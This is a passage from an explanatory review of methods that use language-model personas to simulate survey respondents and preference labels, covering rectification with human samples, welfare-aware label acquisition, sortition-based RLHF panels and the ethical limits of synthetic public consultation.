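The perspectives are meant to directly prevent opinions from narrowing within each group, and they seem to work. Wu and colleagues tested the method on 2,088 questions from international surveys covering 131 countries. Across four open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, its error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that represents each broad community with one specially trained model. On the full set of questions, limiting the method to one perspective per group hurt its performance more than removing either of the other components tested.

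They also checked whether the improvement was real for groups. They used the original survey responses to reconstruct the opinions of 79% of the groups. Simulating several perspectives instead of one reduced the error by 29.9% for groups and 32.9% for countries. This is good evidence, which most simulation studies lack, that the better totals don't come only from errors cancelling out.

The remaining errors are large, though. Qwen2.5, one of the better models, had an average error of 0.268 on the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence that Chen and colleagues used). On a yes-or-no question, that is roughly the error of predicting an 80/20 split when the real one is 50/50, assuming base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, the gap would be wider. An average error of that size is far too big to decide a close vote.

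Equal weighting can distort the result even when the group predictions are perfect. With groups M and N, it would put support for A at 37.5% instead of 44.5%. Splitting N into two age groups with the same opinions would lower it further, to 31.7%. Weighting by population should therefore do better when the group predictions are good. It did slightly worse than equal weighting with Qwen2.5, by 0.275 to 0.268, and Wu and colleagues found that the predictions tended to be worse for larger groups. Equal weights seem to help by limiting the influence of those errors, so a better simulator might need different weights.

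The main comparisons also don't include a predictor that uses no language model. An equal split between the answers would be a useful baseline, because averaging many predictions tends to flatten them, and a flat prediction does fairly well on divisive questions. Wu and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that, on questions where one answer clearly dominated, their method's predictions stayed about as concentrated as those of the other methods, so it wasn't simply flattening every prediction.

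The study therefore supports using several invented perspectives per group, rather than one, when developers have to predict opinion with a small model and no survey. It doesn't show that group members hold those perspectives. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the personas may repeat stereotypes and that the plausibility filter may remove real minorities with unusual combinations of attributes. They say the results should not replace surveys or consultation with the people affected.

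### Accuracy without a voice

Even if a future simulator passed every test and reported exactly 445 people for A and 555 for B, some critics would still object to using it to make decisions on the public's behalf.

The question may soon matter in practice to governments. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that public institutions increasingly use AI to predict reactions to policies, such as how rural voters would respond to a climate law. The article names no agency or decision, so it is at most evidence of interest. Its main concern is that officials will gradually start treating such predictions as public consultation because they are quick and cheap.

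Even an accurate prediction gives no voice to the people it describes. Someone at a public meeting can say that the question is badly put or offer an answer nobody had considered, but a simulator asked to choose between A and B only predicts the choice. The people represented also never agreed to be simulated and may not know about it. Nobody is clearly accountable either. If a simulated resident misstates a community's views, the community can't vote that resident out, and the agency and the model's developer can blame each other. eWEEK argues that communities should be able to see, contest and correct how a model represents them, and that synthetic opinion should never replace legally required consultation.

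An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a deeper reason for doubt, although it doesn't discuss simulated respondents. It criticises the idea that a public is a set of existing opinions to collect and combine. People form many of their political views in families, churches, unions and other groups, and they learn to compromise by dealing repeatedly with the same opponents. Losers accept a result partly because they expect another chance to win.

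One of the essay's examples is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donor families. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most of those involved could accept, and people's ideas of an acceptable algorithm changed during the debate. An accurate simulation in the first year would have missed those changes and given the losing side little reason to accept the outcome.

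This objection is serious for a simulated referendum, but less serious for a company choosing its assistant's default tone, since companies rarely hold a public debate about that anyway. Ordinary opinion polls also give people little voice, though respondents at least agree to take part.

### Speaking for people who are not in the room

Defenders of simulation can reply that the realistic alternative is often no public input. If five developers who all prefer answer A write the care-home advice in an afternoon, model-generated arguments for B may be the only opposing ones they see.

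*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) offers a philosophical version of this argument. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own class, race or talents, which nobody can really do. Neuman suggests that a language model might instead approach impartiality by presenting the arguments of rich and poor, or conservatives and progressives, without belonging to any of these groups. He calls this a "view from everywhere" and treats it as a hypothesis to test. He also warns that training can defeat the purpose by producing one moderate answer that hides several clusters of incompatible views.

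For this use, the model doesn't have to estimate how many people hold a view. Wu and Bodhwani say that a tool for deliberation may reasonably give neglected arguments more prominence than their public support would warrant, as long as its makers say so and don't present the result as an estimate of opinion. The relevant test is validity, meaning whether the people said to hold a view recognise it as theirs.

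This defence works best for views that have a label and plenty of written arguments. A model can probably make a decent case for duty to parents, but it could easily overlook the 40 people who want no advice at all. It may also describe other groups as outsiders see them. After hearing a simulated opponent, the five developers might feel they have done enough and never consult a real one. They could reduce that risk by using the model's arguments to decide whom to invite.

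### Approving one's own agent

In a test with 12 people in Britain, Fell found that letting people help design the agents that represent them may create a new problem, even though it seems like a natural way to deal with missing consent and accountability.

The subject was home energy, which many people find confusing. Each participant first completed a survey about their values, personality and household, and GPT-5 used the answers to draft a description of them. Participants then corrected the description in an interview planned to last an hour. During the interview, they also compared their answers to three scenarios with those of an agent based on the description. If the answers differed significantly, the software revised the description and the agent answered again. Afterwards, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about new scenarios.

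Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. Results were more mixed on the new scenarios, where agents ranged from almost complete agreement with their person to almost none. Agents did best where participants largely agreed with each other, so knowing the individual mattered least.

The errors followed a pattern. The agents never chose a neutral answer, though some people did, and they were much more likely than the people to express strong support or opposition. They also resembled each other more than the people did. One question asked whether an energy system should slow down the charging of electric cars when renewable power is scarce. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the person was against. The people worried about needing the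 car in an emergency, while the agents talked about managing the grid.

Participants had little chance of noticing any of this, because they saw only their own agent and couldn't see that the agents were alike. The interview usually ended after the agent gave a satisfactory answer, and nobody saw the results from the new scenarios. Fell suggests that people may also value something more because they helped make it, and may see a general description as personal because they watched someone personalise it. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds, as AI Frontiers warned might happen with political proxies.

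With 12 participants and no comparison group, the study can't show that taking part in the design caused the overtrust. Participants might have been just as pleased with agents that somebody else had made. Their own answers on unfamiliar subjects may also change from week to week, so some of the mismatches may not be agent errors. These limits explain why Fell says only that participation "may drive overtrust", but they don't explain why the charging errors all went the same way.

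The finding matters most for systems that rely on people to correct their own agents. The care-home vote by proxy gives the right result only if a large majority of the people whose agents misreport them correct the mistake, and people who helped design their agents may be less inclined to look for mistakes. Organisers could ask each owner questions that played no part in the agent's design, then put the same questions to the agent and show the owner every mismatch. They should also show all the owners how closely their agents agree with one another, since no owner can discover that alone.

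## Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Developers can measure a simulator's error by testing it against real people, then use that measurement to correct its answers. Statisticians call this rectification. It requires a human anchor sample, meaning real people's answers to the same question the simulated people answered.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

In the care-home example, the developers know which group each person belongs to but not which answer anyone prefers. The simulator that gives everybody their group's most common answer reports 70% support for A. The developers then draw 200 people at random and ask them. (To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the 1,000 people as a scale model of a much larger public.)

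Suppose the 200 happen to include 150 members of group M, 82 of whom prefer A, and 50 members of group N, 10 of whom prefer A. Real support for A in the sample is 92 out of 200, or 46%. The simulator predicted 75% for the same people, which is 29 points too high, so the developers subtract 29 points from 70% and get 41%.

That is far better than 70%, but the true figure is 44.5%, so the developers would have done better to use the sample's 46% alone. Members of M made up 75% of the sample instead of 70%. In the simulator, belonging to M raises support for A by 100 points, so the five extra points of M produced a five-point adjustment. In reality, belonging to M raises support by 35 points, so the adjustment should have been 1.75 points.

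The remedy is to give the simulator only part of the weight. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, write the general estimate as

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda\hat y_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-\lambda\hat y_j\right),$$

where $\hat y$ is a simulated answer, $y$ a real one, $N$ the number of people simulated and $n$ the number actually asked. With $\lambda=0$ the simulator has no influence, and with $\lambda=1$ the developers subtract its whole error, as above. The estimate is right on average at any fixed $\lambda$, because whatever bias the first sum adds, the second removes. The choice of $\lambda$ affects only how much the estimate varies from sample to sample.

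The best weight is the covariance of the real and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated ones. Here that is $0.0735/0.21=0.35$, which equals the real difference in support between the two groups. With this weight, the unlucky sample gives an estimate of 44.25%.

One sample is weak evidence, so the table shows the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth over many samples of 200.

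| Method | Standard error, in points | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers alone | 3.5 | 200 |
| Full correction, $\lambda=1$ | 3.9 | 159 |
| Best weight, $\lambda=0.35$ | 3.3 | 223 |

At its best weight, the extreme simulator helps as much as adding about 23 respondents, but trusting it fully does as much harm as discarding the answers of 41 people.

### Where the 23 respondents come from

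Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give a simple rule for the gain. If the simulated answers can account for a share $R^2$ of the variance in real ones, and the developers have simulated a very large number of people, then

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{1-R^2}.$$

The extreme simulator uses only the group label, so it can account for at most the share of real variance that lies between the groups. This share, the real eta-squared, is about 0.104. Dividing 200 by the remaining 0.896 gives 223.

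The real eta-squared sets this limit, so exaggerating the differences between groups doesn't increase the gain. A simulator would be worth the same 23 people whether it put the gap between M and N at 10 points or 100, because $\lambda$ rescales the gap to its real size. With more than two groups, a simulator can also get their relative positions wrong, which makes it worth less.

A default shift does even less harm. If the simulator with the ten-point lean towards A reports probabilities, plain subtraction removes the shift and gives the 3.3-point standard error with no adjustment to $\lambda$.

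A more faithful simulated population can be less useful for rectification. A simulator that randomly assigns A to the right share of each group gets the totals right, but its answers barely help developers predict which person prefers what, so it improves the estimate about as much as two extra respondents would. Developers should ask the model for probabilities, or average many runs, before using it for rectification.

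A simulator can do better than group labels only if it predicts differences between people in the same group. The digital twins in the 19-study comparison correlated with their human counterparts at only about 0.20, which would make 200 people's answers about as informative as 208. Richer profiles could help more. The 31 attributes in the European Social Survey study accounted for about 19% of real variation, which would allow a gain of about 24%. But developers would need those attributes, including 21 value ratings that census files don't contain, for a large sample of people they hadn't interviewed about the question.

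Measured gains are in the same modest range. Wei and Zhu estimated 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, one on social attitudes and one on health, and used the Census Bureau's American Community Survey as the large file of people without answers. Conventional predictors trained on survey data improved the estimates by as much as adding 7% to 12% more respondents would. Language models gave smaller gains. Opinions generally benefited less than health outcomes, which is discouraging for aggregating opinions.

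The methods above use a simulator together with human answers. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a way to measure what a simulator is worth alone, by choosing how many simulated answers to count so that the margin of error is wide enough to account for the simulator's error. For the care-home question alone, a 95% interval around the simulated 70% includes the true 44.5% only if the developers calculate it as though at most 12 people had answered. Counting all 1,000 personas would narrow the interval and make the wrong estimate look precise.

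### A test with 100 human answers

Krsteski and colleagues tested rectification on three questions from American surveys. The questions covered how much energy people had consumed in a day, whether people live better than their parents did at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of major cases. Four small language models answered from demographics alone, from personas based on people's past answers, or after fine-tuning on one of two sets of survey data.

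Without correction, the simulations' average error was between 35% and 86% of the true value, depending on the method. (The study's abstract gives 24% as the lower end, but that was the error of a baseline without a language model, which did better on average than every simulation. It reused the previous day's diet and answered the opinion questions at random.) Correction with 100 human answers and the best available $\lambda$ reduced the error to between 2.8% and 5.4%.

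Most of the precision came from the 100 people's answers. Adding simulated answers helped most on the diet question, where using personas increased precision as much as surveying 14% more people would have, but no method's gain averaged more than 7% across the three questions. The weights chosen for the simulated answers ($\lambda$) were also low, averaging about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 made every method less precise than human answers alone, on average by as much as losing between 32% and 43% of the sample would.

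Developers with human answers can also use them to fine-tune the simulator, but they can't use the same answers to correct it afterwards, since a model will look too accurate on its own training data. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers to the diet question between the two uses, the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more for fine-tuning sometimes made the estimates more precise, but also more biased and less predictable. The exact split may not apply to opinions, but the result is evidence against the common practice of using every human answer for fine-tuning.

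### What a corrected average leaves out

Correcting the total can make a group's figure less accurate. If the developers subtract the simulator's average error of 25.5 points from both groups' estimates, estimated support for A in group M falls from 100% to 74.5%, which is closer to the real 55%. In group N it falls from 0% to −25.5%, which is impossible and further from the real 20%. The weighted total is still exactly 44.5%.

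Something similar happened with the diet data, where a correction based on the whole population reduced the error for six of the seven subgroups Krsteski and colleagues checked but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Developers can correct each group separately if they have enough people in it. In the care-home example, though, the simulated answers don't vary within a group, so they drop out of the calculation and leave only the human averages.

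Individual ballots are even harder to correct. Rectification can show that the simulator produced 255 too many supporters of A, but not that it misreported 315 people as supporters and 60 as non-supporters, or who those people are. Any method that depends on how one person's answers combine, such as the opinion groups on Polis or a proportional vote with overlapping approvals, still uses the uncorrected simulated ballots. Krsteski and colleagues acknowledge that rectification adjusts the estimate but leaves the simulated responses as biased as before.

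Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, adjust the mix of simulated people instead. They generate a varied pool of personas and use regression to find weights that make the pool's combined answers match published survey totals, then test the weighted pool on other questions from the same survey. The method costs about 80 cents per survey and needs no data on individuals, but it can only combine answers that the personas already give. In the care-home example, giving M-type personas 44.5% of the weight would produce the right total for A. But every persona also supports the principle that the assistant should always mention the cost of care, so support for it stays at 100% under any weights, while only 60% of real people support it.

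A scattered minority gains nothing from the simulator either. If the developers offer "no advice" as a third option, about eight of the 200 people will choose it, which gives a reasonable estimate of 4%. That estimate comes entirely from the human sample, because the simulated answers don't include the view. If the developers offer only A and B, the view is missing from the human sample too, and rectification can't recover it because it only corrects the answers to the question that was asked.

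A corrected average is most useful for a single decision, such as a referendum, or for the reward gap between one pair of responses. Even then, strong optimisation magnifies the remaining error. With 200 people and the best $\lambda$, an estimate one standard error too high or too low would put support for A at about 48% or 41%. With the earlier penalty of 0.1, the trained assistant would then give answer A about 29% or 3% of the time, instead of the 10% that perfect data would produce. A reward model is also trained on thousands of pairs, and each pair would need its own anchor sample.

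### Choosing which simulated labels to replace

For a large set of comparisons, developers can instead keep most of the simulated labels and replace the worst ones with human labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which labels to replace, called Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition.

Each persona $i$ compares pairs of responses to $M$ prompts. For the pair belonging to prompt $j$, a base model gives the probability $\hat p_{ij}$ that the person prefers the first response, and a human label $Y_{ij}$ would be 1 or 0. If $S$ is the set of comparisons that humans have labelled, the persona's supervision utility is

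$$U_i(S)=1-\frac1M\sum_{j:(i,j)\notin S}\mathbb E\left(\hat p_{ij}-Y_{ij}\right)^2.$$

This is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels, with human labels counted as perfect. It measures how accurately the training data describe a person's preferences, not how much the person likes the finished assistant.

The method then combines the utilities into a measure of welfare:

$$J(S)=\sum_i w_i\,h_\rho\bigl(U_i(S)+\varepsilon\bigr),\qquad h_\rho(u)=\begin{cases}u^\rho/\rho & \rho\neq0\\ \log u & \rho=0\end{cases}$$

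Developers can raise the weight $w_i$ for people who matter especially to the application. The parameter $\rho \le 1$ controls how much priority goes to people the labels describe badly. At $\rho=1$, an improvement counts the same whoever receives it, and as $\rho$ falls, improvements for the worst-described people count for more. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the formula well behaved near zero.

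The developers don't know the human labels in advance, so they have to guess where the base model is wrong. Ding and colleagues ask three larger models for their own predictions and take the average, $\hat\mu_{ij}$. The expected squared error of the base model is then

$$s_{ij}=\hat\mu_{ij}(1-\hat p_{ij})^2+(1-\hat\mu_{ij})\,\hat p_{ij}^2.$$

The algorithm is greedy. At each step, it picks the comparison whose human label would add most to estimated welfare and updates that person's utility, until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that this finds the best overall choice, which greedy methods often miss. It works because a label for one person doesn't affect the gains available for anyone else, and each person's gains shrink as more of their labels arrive.

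The proof covers only the *estimated* welfare, and the estimate depends on the other models. Suppose the base model gives a 90% chance that a member of group M prefers A, when the real chance is 55%. If the other models average 50%, the estimated error is 0.41 and the comparison goes near the top of the list. If they share the stereotype and also give 90%, the estimated error is only 0.09, although the true expected error is 0.37, and the algorithm would use the human labels on other comparisons. This method is least able to find shared stereotypes, which are the most likely errors in a simulated population.

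Ding and colleagues tested the method on Roleplay, a collection of personas with preferences between pairs of responses. They trained a small model on four regional sets, each with 67 to 77 personas and more than 600 comparisons per persona, and replaced 20% of the model's own labels with the dataset's. They measured how well the trained models predicted preferences on new comparisons, both for the same personas and for new ones. Replacing 20% of the labels closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training entirely on AI labels and training entirely on the dataset's true labels. The best competing method closed 50% to 59%.

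The "human" labels in this training experiment came from a model labelling the preferences of Roleplay's synthetic personas. The result therefore shows that 20% of one model's labels can largely correct another model's. No one has tested whether the same share of labels from real people would do as much. Real people are probably harder to predict, and they also contradict themselves, whereas the formula treats each human label as free of error. Supplying 20% of the labels would also take patience, since it means about 120 comparisons per person.

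The study includes 3,130 real Americans from OpinionQA, a dataset of survey answers, but only to test how the method selects which answers to collect. Ding and colleagues trained no assistant on them. With a 20% budget and equal weights, the completed data had an average utility of 58% to 60%, about four points better than when the answers to collect were chosen at random. The base model's own predictions scored only 42% to 44%. Under the same scoring rule, giving every option an equal probability scores 60% on a question with five options and 67% on one with three. The questions had three to five options, so this guess would have matched or beaten the completed data without using any human answers. Making the base model less confident would probably fix much of this before any human answers were collected.

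The fairness settings also had less effect on the trained assistant than one might hope. In the Roleplay data, doubling the priority of a chosen tenth of the personas, with $\rho=1$, gave them more than a third of the budget and raised their utility by 9 to 10 percentage points. But after training, results for the original personas differed by at most 0.13 points across four welfare settings in the two regions tested. Choosing whom the training data describe well doesn't yet give developers much control over whom the assistant serves well.

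### Spending the budget on a representative panel

A developer could spend the same budget on fewer comparisons, all labelled by carefully chosen people. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* using sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies.

Sana and colleagues started with 1,394 raters from PRISM, which records raters' demographics along with their preferences. The lottery drew a panel of 145 whose ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age roughly matched those of American adults. Of all the lotteries that meet such quotas, they used the one that makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, so that people with rare combinations of traits are not shut out. They trained one model on the panel's comparisons alone and another on everyone's, weighting each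 rater by their chance of selection.

The evaluation used the 75-principle constitution that the American public helped write in 2023. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. With the largest model (8 billion parameters), the panel version beat the version trained on all raters 61.8% of the time, despite training on only a tenth as many comparisons. The panel version also beat a version trained on PRISM's own representative sample of 230 Americans 57.6% of the time. The weighted version beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time.

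The 52.0% is probably the better guide to what representative demographics achieve. Sana and colleagues prove that training on a panel has the same objective, averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw, as training on everybody with those weights, so something else must explain part of the panel's much larger lead. They drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky one. Training for the same number of steps also meant going through the panel's data about 20 times, compared with twice for the full set. When they checked this by training the panel model for fewer steps, the models stayed in the same order and the gaps shrank a little.

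The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, since only 56 of the 145 raters were in the United States. A British rater of the right age and religion counted toward an American quota. The test also can't show whether Americans would have preferred the resulting model, because GPT-5.2 did the judging. Sana and colleagues call quotas imperfect proxies for values. A quota for group M would bring in people with M's minority view only because real members of M disagree, and it doesn't specifically protect a view that 1% of people hold.

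The care-home example gives a simpler argument for a panel. If the developers draw 140 people at random from M and 60 from N, in proportion to the groups' real sizes, the standard error is 3.3 points. This matches the simulator's result at its best weight and requires no simulation. But quotas can't turn volunteers into a random sample, so a panel of people who signed up to rate chatbots may be unusually enthusiastic about them.

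Nobody has compared the panel with welfare-aware acquisition on the same people and budget. Acquisition needs a detailed profile of each person and people who will answer whichever comparisons the algorithm picks, while a panel needs only demographics and good recruitment. A panel also lets people say things no model predicted, so it is the safer choice when developers don't yet know what the disagreements are.

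### Planning the human sample

Developers should first decide whom to ask, and the best starting point is a random draw from the people the system will affect, balanced to match known group sizes, because it includes scattered minorities in about the right numbers. If a small group has a label, such as a religious community, developers can recruit extra members directly and give each less weight in the totals. A scattered minority, such as the 40 people who want no advice about care homes, has no label to recruit by, so finding more of them takes a larger general sample.

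How many people to ask depends on how close the vote is and how rare a view the developers want to hear. The care-home vote is 5.5 points from a tie, and bringing the usual 95% margin of error down to 5.5 points takes 314 people. For a view held by a share $p$ of the public, a random sample of $n$ people misses it completely with probability $(1-p)^n$. Having a 95% chance of including at least one holder therefore requires

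$$n\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For a view held by 1% of people, a 95% chance of including at least one holder takes 299 people. One person is enough to put the view on a list of options, but not to show that the answer wasn't a mistake or a joke. A 95% chance of including at least five holders takes a little over 900 people. The right number depends on the purpose, and *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) sets no universal minimum.

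The first thing to ask about is which answers are missing. An open question to part of the sample costs little and can reveal options that neither the developers nor the personas thought of. After that, the developers have to divide the human answers among the questions they have settled on. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, derive a rule for this:

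$$n_q\propto\sqrt{\frac{w_qA_q}{c_q}}.$$

For question $q$, $w_q$ is its importance, $c_q$ is the cost of an answer, and $A_q$ is the variance that remains after making the best use of the simulated answers. For a new question, $A_q$ is estimated from the wording, using old surveys with both human and simulated answers. If that estimate is wrong, the final results become less precise but not biased.

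On two large American datasets, the whole procedure reduced squared error by 11.4% and 10.5% compared with asking the same number of people each question and not using a model. Most of the gain came from asking some questions of more people than others. When every question went to the same number of people, adding simulated answers reduced the error by only 3.6% and 1.5%.

The rule gives the smallest samples to near-unanimous questions, where rare dissent is hardest to find. Suppose the developers have 400 human answers to divide between the care-home question and one about whether the assistant should be polite, which 95% of people support. The rule assigns about 273 answers to the first and 127 to the second. That split makes sense for estimating percentages, but it is a drawback for anyone worried about minorities. Developers can set a minimum for every question before applying the rule.

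Sometimes the simulation isn't worth keeping. In Ye and Yoganarasimhan's data, the best weight on the simulated answers was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one survey and 40 of 133 in the other, often because the model gave almost everybody the same answer. Krsteski and colleagues suggest dropping the simulated answers once the corrected estimate varies as much as the human one, which happens when

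$$\operatorname{Var}(y-\lambda\hat y)+\frac{n}{N}\,\lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)\ge\operatorname{Var}(y).$$

Developers should apply a stricter test by comparing the simulator with ordinary weighting by group size and with a conventional predictor trained on earlier surveys, since either may do just as well without a language model. They should also count the cost of building and checking the simulation. At its best weight, the care-home simulator would cut the number of people needed from 314 to 281. If it costs more than 33 interviews, the developers should drop it and interview the other 33 people.
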